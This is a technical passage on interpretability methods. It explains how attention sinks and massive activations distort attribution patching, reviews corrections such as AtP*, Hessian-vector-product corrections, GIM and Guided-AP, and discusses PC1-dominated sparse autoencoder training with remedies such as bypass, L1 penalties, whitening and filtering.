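### The first-order estimate and what it misses

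Let $M(a)$ be the score as a function of one component's activation, and let $\delta$ be the change that the patch makes. Along the straight line from $a$ to $a+\delta$, the score is a function of one variable, $f(t)=M(a+t\delta)$. Integration by parts gives the true effect of the patch:

$$f(1)-f(0)=f'(0)+\int_0^1(1-t)\,f''(t)\,dt.$$

The chain rule gives $f'(0)=\nabla M\cdot\delta$, which is the attribution-patching estimate, and $f''(t)=\delta^\top H(a+t\delta)\,\delta$. If $H$ were constant along the line, the integral would be exactly $\tfrac12\delta^\top H(a)\,\delta$. If $H$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the integral differs from this value by at most $L\lVert\delta\rVert^3/6$.

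Doubling the size of a patch, $\delta$, doubles the attribution patching estimate, quadruples the leading error and can multiply the further error by eight. A hub causes no error of its own if its activation is the same in both runs ($\delta=0$), but if the activation differs, its $\delta$ can be among the largest in the network.

### Attention saturated by a sink

Suppose a query's score is 6 for the sink and 0 for each of 20 other tokens. Since $e^6\approx403$, the sink's attention weight is 403/423, or 0.95, and every other token's is 0.0024. If a patch raises one of those tokens' scores to 6, its attention weight rises by 0.486 to 403/826, or 0.488.

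The derivative of an attention weight $s$ with respect to its own score is $s(1-s)$, which is about 0.0024 here. Attribution patching multiplies this by the score change of 6 and predicts a rise of 0.014, about 34 times too small. Most of this error comes from the sink. Without it, the same patch would raise the token's attention from 0.05 to 0.955, and attribution patching would predict a rise of 0.285, about a third of the actual rise.

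If the sink is a no-op, the head goes from adding almost nothing to adding about half of the token's value vector. The gradient therefore underestimates the effect of components that activate a dormant head.

If the analyst starts from the other run, attribution patching overestimates the effect instead. The token's score there equals the sink's, so the gradient is about 0.25. Lowering the score from 6 to 0 is then predicted to reduce the attention weight by 1.5, which is impossible and about three times the true value. Running attribution patching in both directions can reveal this kind of error, but in a full network the two results can also legitimately disagree because they test different things.

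### Massive activations in RMSNorm

RMSNorm computes $y=\sqrt d\,x/\lVert x\rVert$. Since $\partial\lVert x\rVert/\partial x_j=x_j/\lVert x\rVert$, the quotient rule gives

$$\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_j}=\sqrt d\left(\frac{\mathbf 1[i=j]}{\lVert x\rVert}-\frac{x_ix_j}{\lVert x\rVert^3}\right),
\qquad
J=\frac{\sqrt d}{\lVert x\rVert}\left(I-\frac{xx^\top}{\lVert x\rVert^2}\right).$$

The matrix in brackets removes the part of a change that points along $x$, because lengthening a vector doesn't alter its normalised version. The rest is multiplied by $\sqrt d/\lVert x\rVert$. In a space with thousands of dimensions, most changes are nearly perpendicular to $x$, so a position whose vector is 100 times as long as usual has about 1/100 of the usual sensitivity to them.

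For small changes, the gradient correctly measures this low sensitivity, but it gives a poor estimate when a patch removes the massive activation itself. Suppose one channel holds 100 and all the others together have length 1. After normalisation, the others have length 0.01, in units of $\sqrt d$. Zeroing the massive channel raises this to 1, a gain of 0.99. The gradient predicts a gain of only 0.01 because the prediction applies the low initial sensitivity to the whole change.

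A common remedy is to treat the divisor $\lVert x\rVert$ as a constant when computing the gradient. Kramár and colleagues discuss this suggestion from their co-author Neel Nanda, who reasoned that the clean and patched vectors usually have similar lengths but may point in different directions. If the lengths are equal, the constant divisor gives the exact change in the normalised vector, whereas the full derivative wrongly drops the part of the change along $x$. But if a patch replaces a vector of length 100 with one of length 1, the constant divisor makes the new vector appear at 1/100 of its true normalised size. The remedy therefore suits swaps between two ordinary vectors or between two hubs, but not swaps between an ordinary vector and a hub.

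### AtP* and saturated attention

The first systematic fix for saturation was AtP*, the method that gives the 2024 paper by Kramár and colleagues its title. For a patched query or key, AtP* recomputes the softmax exactly and uses a gradient only for what comes afterwards:

$$\hat I=\big(A_{\mathrm{patched}}-A_{\mathrm{clean}}\big)^\top\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial A}.$$

In the example above, the correction would use the true rise of 0.486 instead of the predicted 0.014. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes. On a factual prompt in Pythia-12B, many of the important nodes that plain attribution patching had missed were queries and keys whose patches caused large changes in attention. With the correction, far fewer important nodes were missed.

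AtP* also addresses cancellation between direct and indirect effects. Suppose a component directly raises the score by 10 and lowers it by 9 through later layers. Its true effect is 1, but overestimating the indirect part by 10% reduces the estimate to 0.1. AtP* blocks the gradient through one layer at a time, which disrupts the cancellation, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. This takes one backward pass per layer. Hubs have many indirect paths and may be especially prone to cancellation, though the experiments did not test that. Averaging over many prompt pairs also helps, since a close cancellation on one pair rarely recurs on the next. For a set of prompts, the paper therefore recommends only the softmax correction for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons.

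### Curvature of the whole network

The softmax correction reduces the error from one nonlinear step, but later layers add more. In Zhang and Wang's experiments, the curvature of the final score with respect to a neuron's input was 2 to 66 times the curvature of the neuron's own activation function, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. Correcting the estimate with the neuron's own curvature gave errors above 750%, larger than those with no correction.

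They therefore compute the second-order term for the whole network. The product $H\delta$ requires only one extra backward pass, because the software can differentiate $\nabla M\cdot\delta$ directly without building the enormous matrix $H$. The corrected estimate is

$$\hat\Delta_{\mathrm{HVP}}=\hat\Delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta,
\qquad
\tilde R=\frac{|\delta^\top H\delta|}{2|\hat\Delta|}.$$

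HVP stands for Hessian-vector product, and $\hat\Delta$ is the ordinary estimate. The reliability score $\tilde R$ compares the correction with the estimate. A score near 0 suggests the estimate is sound, while a score near 1 means the correction is about as large as the estimate and could reverse its sign. For large patches, the method can split $\delta$ into $K$ steps and apply the correction at each step, which reduces the bound on the remaining error by a factor of $K^2$.

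The main tests covered models from 124 million to 9 billion parameters and three kinds of task. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model completes a sentence like the one about Michael and Jessica with the right name. In the greater-than task, it completes a range of years with an end year later than the start year. In the factual task, it supplies a well-known fact. The table gives the average error for the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

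| Model and task | Plain estimate | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B, factual | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, greater-than | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, factual | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

On Llama 3.1 8B, the correction removes 82% of the error on IOI, its largest improvement on that model, but less than a tenth on the factual task. On Pythia-410M, a single second-order step more than doubles the error because the patches are too large for it. Integrated gradients, an older method that averages the gradient along the whole path, was about as accurate as the five-step correction on most of the smaller models. Applying it to each head of Llama 3.1 8B would take about 25 GPU-days per task.

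Plain attribution patching underestimated the effect on IOI of a GPT-2 head that detects repeated names. Exact patching gave an effect of 0.765, the seventh largest, but attribution patching gave 0.174 and ranked the head 27th. The one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. A reliability score of 1.32 correctly marked the first estimate as doubtful. Zhang and Wang report that plain attribution patching tends to underestimate heads whose clean activations have a large norm.

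The score flags most bad estimates but also many good ones. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. It flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had errors that large.

The score also detects some hub errors that the correction cannot fix. In the softmax example, the score is about 3, but the one-step correction raises the predicted gain in attention only from 0.014 to 0.056. In the RMSNorm example, the score is about 1, and the correction raises the prediction from 0.01 to 0.02. With five steps, the softmax prediction rises to 0.476, which is nearly correct, but the RMSNorm prediction reaches only 0.13 because most of the change happens just before the massive activation reaches zero.

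The score does not detect a large error when the patched token starts with the same attention weight as the sink, because the second derivative of the token's weight is then close to zero. The score is only 0.07 in this case, although the estimated fall is three times too large. A low score is more convincing when the estimate in the opposite direction also has a low score.

### Other changes to the backward pass

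Relevance patching replaces the gradient in attribution patching with a quantity from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for tracing a network's output back to its inputs. It leaves the forward pass unchanged, but in the backward pass it treats the normalisation divisor and the attention weights as constants, replaces each activation function with a fixed multiplier, and halves the gradient through gated products. *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on 100 IOI prompts. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, its correlation with exact patching was 0.956, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. The gains for attention outputs were smaller.

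The halving rule works well for the MLPs that create massive activations. Their output is roughly quadratic in the input's alignment, so the gradient predicts about twice the true effect of removing that alignment, and halving corrects for this. The rule is less accurate for partial changes. If a patch halves the alignment, the output falls by about 75%, while the rule predicts 50% and the ordinary gradient predicts 100%.

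Treating attention weights as constants is a more serious problem when sinks are present, because a neuron that works by moving a head's attention to the first token gets no credit for that effect. In the softmax example, relevance patching would predict no change in attention. Reversing the patch does not help, because the backward pass still ignores this route. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), for example, takes the gradient on the corrupted input but uses the same kind of replacement rules.

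Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, keep the path through the softmax and try to improve its gradient. They point out that a head can repair itself. If two tokens each receive half the attention and have the same value vector, lowering either score moves the attention to the other token and leaves the output unchanged. With $g_j$ as the gradient of the score with respect to attention weight $s_j$, the gradient with respect to attention score $a_j$ is

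$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_j}=s_j\sum_{k\ne j}s_k\,(g_j-g_k).$$

It vanishes when all the tokens that receive attention contribute equally, even if together they determine the output.

Two no-op sinks fit this description, since both have value vectors near zero. Suppose each sink has an attention score of 6 and each of 20 other tokens has a score of 0. The other tokens then receive 2.4% of the attention in total. Lowering one sink's score to 0 raises this to 4.7%, but lowering both raises it to 91%. An analyst who patched the first token and the first period one at a time in Llama 2 7B could therefore wrongly conclude that neither keeps a head switched off.

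The proposed correction, GIM, computes the softmax gradient at a higher temperature, which spreads the attention more evenly and keeps the gradient from vanishing. It also treats the normalisation divisor as a constant and halves gradients that pass through products. At the temperature of 2 that Edin and colleagues use, the ordinary token in the saturated example would have a weight of 0.025 instead of 0.0024. The estimated effect of that token would grow several times but still fall far short of the true change.

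GIM aims to estimate the effect of changing several attention scores together, so how well it performs depends on the test. On a public benchmark that scores whole circuits, it averaged 2.13, against 0.93 for edge attribution patching, which applies the same gradient estimate to the connections between components. On Zhang and Wang's test of individual heads, it was less accurate than plain attribution patching in 12 of 13 settings. For Llama 3.1 8B on IOI, GIM's error was 30.6% and attribution patching's was 19.8%. GIM is therefore reasonable for proposing a circuit but poor for estimating how much a single head matters.

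### Calibrating with a few exact measurements

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) leaves the gradient calculation unchanged and corrects its estimates using errors measured by exact patching. The method, Guided-AP, has two versions. The version for a single prompt patches a small but varied sample of components exactly, takes the median error and adds it to the estimate for every component it has not measured. It uses the rest of its budget to patch exactly the components with the largest estimates. On MLP neurons in Gemma 2 9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same running time for exact patches alone.

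The median corrects an error that most components share, so it will not fix an unusual error at a hub. An analyst also should not use errors at the components with the largest estimates to correct the rest. When Zhang and colleagues shifted the remaining estimates by the median of those errors, the average error rose in eight of nine settings.

The other version learns each component's typical error from earlier prompts, which seems better suited to hubs that behave similarly on every text. On factual prompts, it cut the error in components' estimated average effects by 75% to 79% without any exact measurements on the new prompts. But for Qwen2.5 7B on IOI, it raised the error by 52%, probably because the measured components were not representative. Where it helped, it would take 500 to 2,700 prompts to save as much computation as calibration used.

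### How much of the evidence comes from hubs

The studies that intervene directly on hubs patch them exactly. For example, Fesser and colleagues changed the values and attention of sinks, and other experiments zeroed the massive activations in Llama 2 or slightly changed channel 447 in GPT-2. These studies show what hubs do, but they do not measure how accurately gradients would have predicted those effects.

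None of the studies of attribution patching reports errors for sinks or massive activations separately. Every prompt pair that Kramár and colleagues list begins with a shared BOS token, so a hub at that position is the same in both prompts and could not contribute an error of its own. Most of Zhang and Wang's prompt pairs differ in a name or a single token after the start, which also leaves a first-token hub unchanged.

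Some of Jafari and colleagues' results are consistent with a hub problem. The median error for patches to the residual stream was 45% in Pythia-410M and 42% in GPT-2, compared with 4% and 5% for attention heads. They repeat Nanda's explanation that large activations and normalisation cause the failures in the residual stream. But the inputs to neurons, which are not massive activations, had errors of 35% and 33% in the same two models, so large errors are evidently common even without hubs.

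The worry looks exaggerated in one case. On IOI, attribution patching already had a correlation of at least 0.9996 with exact patching for about 2,500 SAE features in each of two layers of GPT-2. Each patch changed the activation along only one feature's direction, which is probably a small enough change for a linear estimate to work well.

The claim that hubs distort attribution patching therefore rests mainly on the mathematics of softmax and RMSNorm. Researchers could test it by sorting the errors for queries and keys by the sink's share of attention, then repeating the measurement with the sinks misaligned.

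### Screen, flag, patch exactly

Before computing any gradients, the analyst should locate the sinks and massive activations in both runs and record $\delta$ at those positions. Where $\delta$ is zero, the hub needs no further work in this comparison. If a shifted period or missing start token makes $\delta$ large, the analyst should change the prompts. If the hub differs because the task requires it, exact patching is the only safe choice, and it is practical because there are few hubs. For two sink tokens in a 32-layer model, patching the residual stream at each sink and layer takes 64 runs per prompt pair.

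For everything else, plain attribution patching is a good first screen, with the softmax recomputed for queries and keys. The score should be a logit difference or a log probability. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) explains that a KL divergence from the clean run is at its minimum before any patch, so its gradient is zero for every component. The paper also shows that a screen is not enough. In a small model that completes Python documentation, attribution scores explained only 27% of the variance in the exact effects and were typically about twice as large as those effects. Running a search based on exact patching on the reduced graph improved the circuit.

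The next step is to flag doubtful estimates. On GPT-2, a reliability threshold of 0.1 kept 97% of the benefit of the full correction with 28% of the compute. A threshold of 0.3 takes less compute but misses more. In Pythia-410M, it flagged 7% of components and reduced the median error by only 10%, whereas correcting every component reduced it by about 70%. If the first-order estimate is close to zero, the analyst should look at the absolute size of the second-order term, because their ratio becomes meaningless. The analyst should also flag queries and keys in heads with a strong sink if patching them moves much attention, even when their reliability scores look good.

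The five-step correction can then reorder the flagged components, but those on the final list need exact patches. Pairs of sinks that could replace each other also need exact patches, both separately and together. To check for misses among the remaining components, Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of them and calculate an upper limit on the largest effect still hidden. The calculation assumes that effects roughly add up, so it can miss redundant sinks that no one has patched together.

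If the resulting circuit still doesn't reproduce the behaviour, the analyst may have to stop screening with gradients. In *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of how models balance parentheses, edge attribution patching did not produce reasonably faithful circuits. The researchers instead patched attention heads exactly and kept every MLP layer in the circuit to limit the computation.

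## Training and scoring sparse autoencoders when one direction dominates

Analysts who want finer units than heads and neurons can train an SAE on the residual stream and patch its features instead. In the middle layers, however, massive activations can put nearly all of the variance along PC1. An SAE that minimises squared error then has to reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly before anything else affects its loss much. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on ten models and found that, as a result, the features whose removal does the most damage often appear in only one training run, and the usual accuracy score is a poor measure of how well the SAE reproduces anything outside PC1.

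### Features that change with the seed

Even without hubs, SAEs trained on the same data usually learn different features if they start from different random seeds, which set their initial weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, matched the features of such SAEs one to one and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its partner. Only 30% of features were shared in SAEs with 131,000 features trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B. SAEs with an L1 penalty on their activations shared more of their features than TopK SAEs, which instead keep only the $k$ largest activations on each token.

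*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the features that failed to recur were unimportant, which makes their instability matter less. The paper studied 96 TopK SAEs trained on layer 7 of GPT-2. About 10% of features recurred in at most one in twenty of the other runs. Masking a random sample of these unstable features did much less harm to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than masking a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable features also spanned similar subspaces in every run, as if each run had learned different axes for the same subspace.

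Delisle and Tan found the opposite among the most important features. They studied GPT-2, four sizes of Pythia, Qwen 2.5 7B, two sizes of Llama 3.1 and two of Gemma 2. For each model, they trained TopK SAEs with $k=64$ on 5 million activations from the middle layer, usually with five seeds. Each SAE had four times as many features as the residual stream has channels. They measured a feature's importance by running the model on the SAE's reconstruction, setting that feature to zero and recording the rise in loss. They counted a feature as recurring in another run if any decoder direction in that run had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the feature's own.

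In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features failed to recur in another run, compared with about 27 expected for 50 features picked at random. Qwen 2.5 7B and the three larger Pythia models were similar, with 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 missing. The problem is confined to the top of the ranking. Among GPT-2's 150 most important features, 46% recurred, about the same as in the whole dictionary, as did 60% of the top 300.

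The two studies are compatible. Gerasimov and colleagues sampled from all unstable features, so a few dozen very damaging ones would have little effect on the overall result. Their SAEs explained only 89% of the variance, less than the 97% that PC1 alone accounts for in Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 activations. Massive activations therefore probably made up much less of the variance in Gerasimov and colleagues' data.

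### Many ways to rebuild one direction

Two SAEs can both reconstruct PC1 perfectly without sharing any features. Suppose there are three channels, PC1 is the first, and a token has the vector (100, 0, 0). One SAE reconstructs it from two features with directions (0.5, 0.87, 0) and (0.5, −0.87, 0), each with an activation of 100. The second components cancel and the first components add up to 100. Another SAE does the same with (0.5, 0, 0.87) and (0.5, 0, −0.87). Both reconstructions are exact, but each feature of the first SAE has a cosine similarity of only 0.25 with each feature of the second.

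Delisle and Tan prove the general version. Let $v$ be the PC1 direction, $u$ any unit vector perpendicular to it, and $\theta$ an angle between 0 and 90 degrees. A signal $av$ with $a>0$ is then

$$av=\frac{a}{2\cos\theta}\,(d_++d_-),\qquad d_\pm=\cos\theta\,v\pm\sin\theta\,u.$$

Every choice of $u$ and $\theta$ gives an exact reconstruction with only two active features. The TopK objective limits the number of active features and ignores their size, so it doesn't favour one of these solutions over another, or over a single feature that points along $v$.

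The same example shows why removing one of these features does so much damage. Without the first feature, the reconstruction becomes (50, −87, 0). This halves the PC1 component and adds a large error in the second channel, where the original vector was zero. Removing both features would leave no error in that channel. If the analyst removes only the PC1 part of the first feature, the result is (50, 0, 0), which RMSNorm turns into the same vector as (100, 0, 0), so later blocks would receive the same input.

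Delisle and Tan's ablations fit this account. In GPT-2, removing only the part of each feature that lies outside PC1 reproduced 97.5% of the damage from removing whole features. The results for the top 50 features of Qwen 2.5 7B compare removing the features one at a time with removing them all together, measured by the increase in loss in nats per prediction.

| Part removed from each feature | One feature at a time, effects added up | All 50 features at once |
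|---|---|---|
| The whole feature | 5.50 | 5.65 |
| Only the PC1 part | 0.28 | 4.43 |
| Only the rest | 5.07 | 1.98 |

Single ablations do harm mostly by breaking a cancellation outside PC1, while the joint ablation does harm mostly by removing PC1 itself, so the matching totals in the first row don't mean the features are additive. The locality assumption fails here, because the effect of changing one feature alone is a poor guide to what the group does.

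Each of the ten models has between 38 and 106 such features, which Delisle and Tan call tiles. They make up about 1% of the features that are ever active. Tiles are partly aligned with PC1, with a squared cosine of at least 0.01 or 0.03 depending on the model, and at most 2.6% of them recur in another run. Five of the ten SAEs also have one or two features that point almost exactly along PC1, and these recur every time. On tokens with massive activations in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen 2.5 7B, about 63 of the 64 active features are at least slightly aligned with PC1, so almost none are left to represent anything else about the token.

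The proof covers less than the experiments because it treats PC1 as the only signal. Real tokens also have other content, and the rest of the dictionary adapts to whichever tiles a run learns. When Delisle and Tan kept the other features fixed and retrained only the PC1-aligned group from 40 new starting points, none came within 1% of the original error. So although different runs reach different solutions, these solutions can't be freely swapped after training.

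### The error outside PC1

Researchers usually score an SAE by the share of the activation variance that it fails to explain. Let $e_t=x_t-\hat x_t$ be the reconstruction error at token $t$ and $\mu$ the mean activation. The total error is

$$E_{\mathrm{total}}=\frac{\sum_t\lVert e_t\rVert^2}{\sum_t\lVert x_t-\mu\rVert^2}.$$

PC1 and the directions perpendicular to it are orthogonal, so the squared error splits into two parts, and so does the variance. If $w_1$ is PC1's share of the variance, then

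$$E_{\mathrm{total}}=w_1E_{\mathrm{PC1}}+(1-w_1)E_{\mathrm{content}}.$$

Content variance is the variance that remains once PC1 is removed, and $E_{\mathrm{content}}$ is the share of it that the SAE misses. Delisle and Tan found that errors along PC1 make up less than 0.3% of the total squared error. Dropping that term gives

$$E_{\mathrm{content}}\approx\frac{E_{\mathrm{total}}}{1-w_1}.$$

For GPT-2, the total error is about 0.4% and $w_1$ is about 0.97, so the content error should be about 0.4%/0.03, or 13%. The unrounded figures give 14.1%, which matches Delisle and Tan's direct measurement.

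In the five-token example that introduced PC1, an SAE that reproduced only the massive channel would explain 99.9% of the variance but have a content error of 100%.

| Model | Total error | Content error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.037% | 33.0% | 891 |
| GPT-2 | 0.44% | 14.1% | 32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.83% | 25.5% | 31 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.86% | 22.7% | 26 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 4.7% | 20.8% | 4.5 |
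| Gemma 2 9B | 6.7% | 21.7% | 3.3 |

The SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B have the lowest total error in the table, explaining 99.96% of the variance. But they miss a third of the content variance, more than the SAEs for any other model in the table, so an analyst who chose between models by total error would pick the wrong one.

Text length has a similar effect, because massive activations make up a smaller share of the activations in longer texts. Delisle and Tan tested a publicly released SAE for Pythia-160M at three context lengths. Its total error was 2.4% with 128 tokens, 6.3% with 512 and 11.9% with 2,049, while the content error stayed between 17.8% and 19.4%. Two papers that evaluate the same SAE on texts of different lengths could therefore report total errors that differ by a factor of five.

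The content error is easy to calculate for an existing SAE because it requires only PC1 and the activations used for the ordinary score. It also confirms that the SAEs have learned real structure. A reconstruction using the 64 best principal components outside PC1 for each token missed 36% of GPT-2's content variance, more than twice as much as the SAE missed.

### Taking PC1 out

Delisle and Tan's main remedy is to remove PC1 before training and add it back afterwards, which they call bypass. If $S$ is the SAE and $v_1$ the PC1 direction, the new reconstruction is

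$$\hat x=\mu+p+S(x-\mu-p),\qquad p=v_1v_1^{\top}(x-\mu).$$

The language model still receives the PC1 component it needs for its attention sinks, and the SAE no longer has to rebuild it.

A simpler remedy leaves the SAE unchanged and drops from the importance ranking every feature whose squared cosine with PC1 is at least 0.01. This excludes 0.7% to 3.9% of features. The table gives the percentage of features that recur in another run.

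| Model | Whole dictionary | Top 50 | Top 50, aligned features dropped | Top 50, trained without PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46.6% | 5.5% | 77.5% | 73.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 62.9% | 6.0% | 90.0% | 92.0% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 62.4% | 4.0% | 96.0% | 95.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 47.8% | 6.0% | 95.0% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.2% | 39.5% | 90.5% | 94.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 58.1% | 87.0% | 96.0% | 93.5% |
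| Gemma 2 9B | 58.1% | 92.0% | 92.0% | 94.5% |

Both remedies make the top features far more reproducible, and the less demanding one works about as well for rankings. The features it selects have an average effect of 0.013 nats in GPT-2, compared with 0.097 for the original top 50, but most of the original features' effect came from broken cancellations.

Only retraining improves the reconstruction itself. In Qwen 2.5 7B, it reduced the content error by 34% and the harm from replacing the real activation with the reconstruction by 44%. In the other models, it reduced content error by 0.8% to 4.9% and harm by 0.6% to 10.6%. Qwen probably gains more because its ordinary tokens also use many PC1-aligned features, about 27 of 64, compared with about three in GPT-2.

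Part of the improvement comes from the extra number that bypass stores for each token, the PC1 coefficient. When bypass used 63 features plus this coefficient to equalize the budget, Qwen kept 99% of its reduction in content error, while GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 2B kept 68% to 80%.

Bypass also leaves PC1 unexplained. This often matters little. Classifiers trained on the full activations of eight models to recognise sentiment, topic or emotion were as accurate without PC1 as with it, to within 0.2 percentage points. But when a linear model was used to predict the surprisal of the next token in Llama 3.1 8B, removing PC1 lowered its $R^2$ from 0.55 to 0.19, probably because PC1 marks the BOS token, after which the next word is hard to guess. A circuit that uses bypass features should therefore keep PC1 as a separate node, and the analyst should patch that node to test whether its value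 matters for the task.

### Penalising large activations

An L1 penalty helps resolve the ambiguity during training because it penalises the sum of the activations, which is smaller for a single aligned feature. In the three-channel example, the two tiles need activations that add up to 200, while a single feature along PC1 needs only 100. In general, the pair needs a total of $a/\cos\theta$ and the aligned feature needs $a$.

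Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to the TopK loss. In GPT-2, a coefficient of 0.3 raised the share of the top 50 that recurs from 6.4% to 94.9%. The average number of active features fell only slightly, from 64.0 to 63.5, and the content error stayed at 13.9%. In Pythia-1.4B, a coefficient of 0.1 raised the share from 10% to 94%, again without harming the reconstruction.

These gains appear to have little downside, but they depend on the coefficient. With a coefficient of 10, Pythia-1.4B's SAEs used only eight features per token and missed 54% of the content variance. In a separate GPT-2 experiment with slightly different training settings, the coefficient of 0.3 that had worked well earlier made the SAEs collapse, with almost no active features and a content error of 100%.

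In GPT-2, the penalty increased the number of partly aligned features from 65 to about 1,300 per SAE. Under the simple argument, it should have replaced the tiles with one aligned feature. Most of the partly aligned features now recurred, but they made up 73% of the top 50. A reproducible ranking can therefore still consist largely of features that help rebuild a hub, which an analyst looking for task-specific features would have to filter out.

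Standard SAEs trained with ReLU and an L1 penalty did not have this problem in any of the eight models tested, and 95% to 100% of their top 50 features recurred. BatchTopK and JumpReLU, two popular alternatives to TopK, did have it in the affected models. BatchTopK limits the number of active features per batch instead of per token, and JumpReLU gives each feature its own activation threshold. Standard SAEs are an older design and reconstruct less accurately. In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that they explained 83% of the variance with about 62 active features, while TopK explained 89% with 64.

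Starting one feature in the PC1 direction is another way to break the tie. In GPT-2, this reduced the typical number of tiles from 65 to one and raised the share of the top 50 that recurs from 5.5% to 68%, but it increased the content error from 14.9% to 16.5%. The result also shows that TopK can keep an aligned solution, even though training rarely finds one.

### Whitening and filtering

Whitening rescales the activations so that every direction has the same variance. The SAE receives $z=C^{-1/2}x$ instead of $x$, where $C$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) argues that this prevents high-variance directions from dominating training and removes correlations that interfere with learning features.

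Filtering instead removes the tokens that create the dominant direction. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024), a suite of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, excluded BOS, end-of-text and padding tokens from both training and scoring. It also divided all activations by one fixed number, which makes training settings easier to transfer between layers but leaves PC1's share of the variance unchanged. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) dropped activations with extremely large norms during training but gives no cutoff. These outliers were most common in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially at the first token.

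Delisle and Tan compared these approaches, allowing each 64 coefficients per token. Their filter dropped training activations whose norm was more than ten times the median. In the table, ordinary tokens are those whose activations fall below that cutoff, and the loss is the model's loss when it runs on the reconstructed activations of every token.

| Training | GPT-2, content error on ordinary tokens | GPT-2, loss | Qwen 2.5 7B, content error on ordinary tokens | Qwen 2.5 7B, loss |
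|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 13.6% | 4.114 | 27.8% | 2.505 |
| PC1 removed and added back | 13.4% | 4.116 | 23.6% | 2.465 |
| Whitened | 13.4% | 4.136 | 22.8% | 2.465 |
| Extreme norms dropped | 13.4% | 5.320 | 34.3% | 2.866 |

In Qwen, whitening gives slightly lower content error than bypass, but it raises the total error to 2.4 times the standard value because it gives PC1 no special weight. In GPT-2, whitening makes the loss slightly worse. The comparison measured only reconstruction, so it does not show whether whitening also makes the top features recur.

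An SAE trained without extreme-norm activations works about as well as other SAEs on GPT-2's ordinary tokens but fails badly on the massive ones, which were excluded from its training. Leaving those tokens' activations unchanged when running the model on the reconstruction avoids this problem. Analysts who download a filtered SAE and apply it to every position will damage the attention sinks and may attribute the effects to the features.

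The choice of tokens can greatly change the scores of released SAEs. Using *Qwen-Scope*'s SAEs on all tokens of Qwen3-8B, Delisle and Tan found content errors 92 to 220 times the total error at layers 7 and 18. After they removed the activations with extreme norms, the ratio fell to about 1.03. OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 normalise each token separately, and one of them had a ratio of 10.9 on the original activations but 1.03 on the normalised ones. The median ratio across the Gemma Scope SAEs was 1.05, so the scores for most of that suite are not misleading in this way. The middle layers are an exception. At layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, a ratio of 1.56 implies that PC1 holds about 36% of the variance even without the special tokens.

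When massive activations occur only at the first position, dropping that position is enough. In GPT-2, Delisle and Tan left their SAEs unchanged but ignored the loss at the first position when ranking features, and the share of the top 50 features that recurs rose from 5.5% to 70%. Models such as Qwen 2.5 7B also have outliers at other positions, so they need a filter based on norms.

### Tests on tasks

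A feature can recur in another run without being useful, so Delisle and Tan tested whether the corrected rankings help to find features that control a behaviour. They used sentences in which the model must choose between "is" and "are". From the top 50 features in each ranking, they picked the five that best changed the verb on a separate set of examples. They then copied those features' activations from a sentence with a singular subject into one with a plural subject, or the reverse. An edit succeeded if it switched the model's preferred verb and a control edit did not. The control edit used activations from a sentence where only another noun had changed.

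| Model | Original top 50 | Aligned features dropped | Trained without PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0% | 9.0% | 7.1% |
| Pythia-160M | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0% | 31.9% | 37.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.1% |

Pythia-1.4B went from failing on every example to succeeding on nearly a third. One feature accounted for almost all of the improvement, since editing it alone gave 31.8% success. The original ranking placed that feature outside the top 50, below features that help reconstruct PC1. Copying those features from one sentence to the other would change little, because the massive activations are probably almost identical in both.

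The gains were smaller on indirect object identification. In a version of the experiment that edited the reconstruction itself, dropping aligned features raised success from 0.4% to 12.3% in GPT-2, but no other model exceeded 4% with any ranking. Better rankings help most when a few features at the chosen layer control the behaviour.

Descriptions of the top features also improved in the most affected models. One language model wrote a description of each feature from examples, and another used the description to predict where the feature would be active. For Pythia-1.4B's 100 most important features, the prediction score rose from 0.55 to 0.73 after bypass, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the models swapped roles, the score rose less, from 0.67 to 0.74. But in Llama 3.1 8B the score fell by about 0.1 with either assignment of roles, and in Gemma 2 2B it fell slightly.

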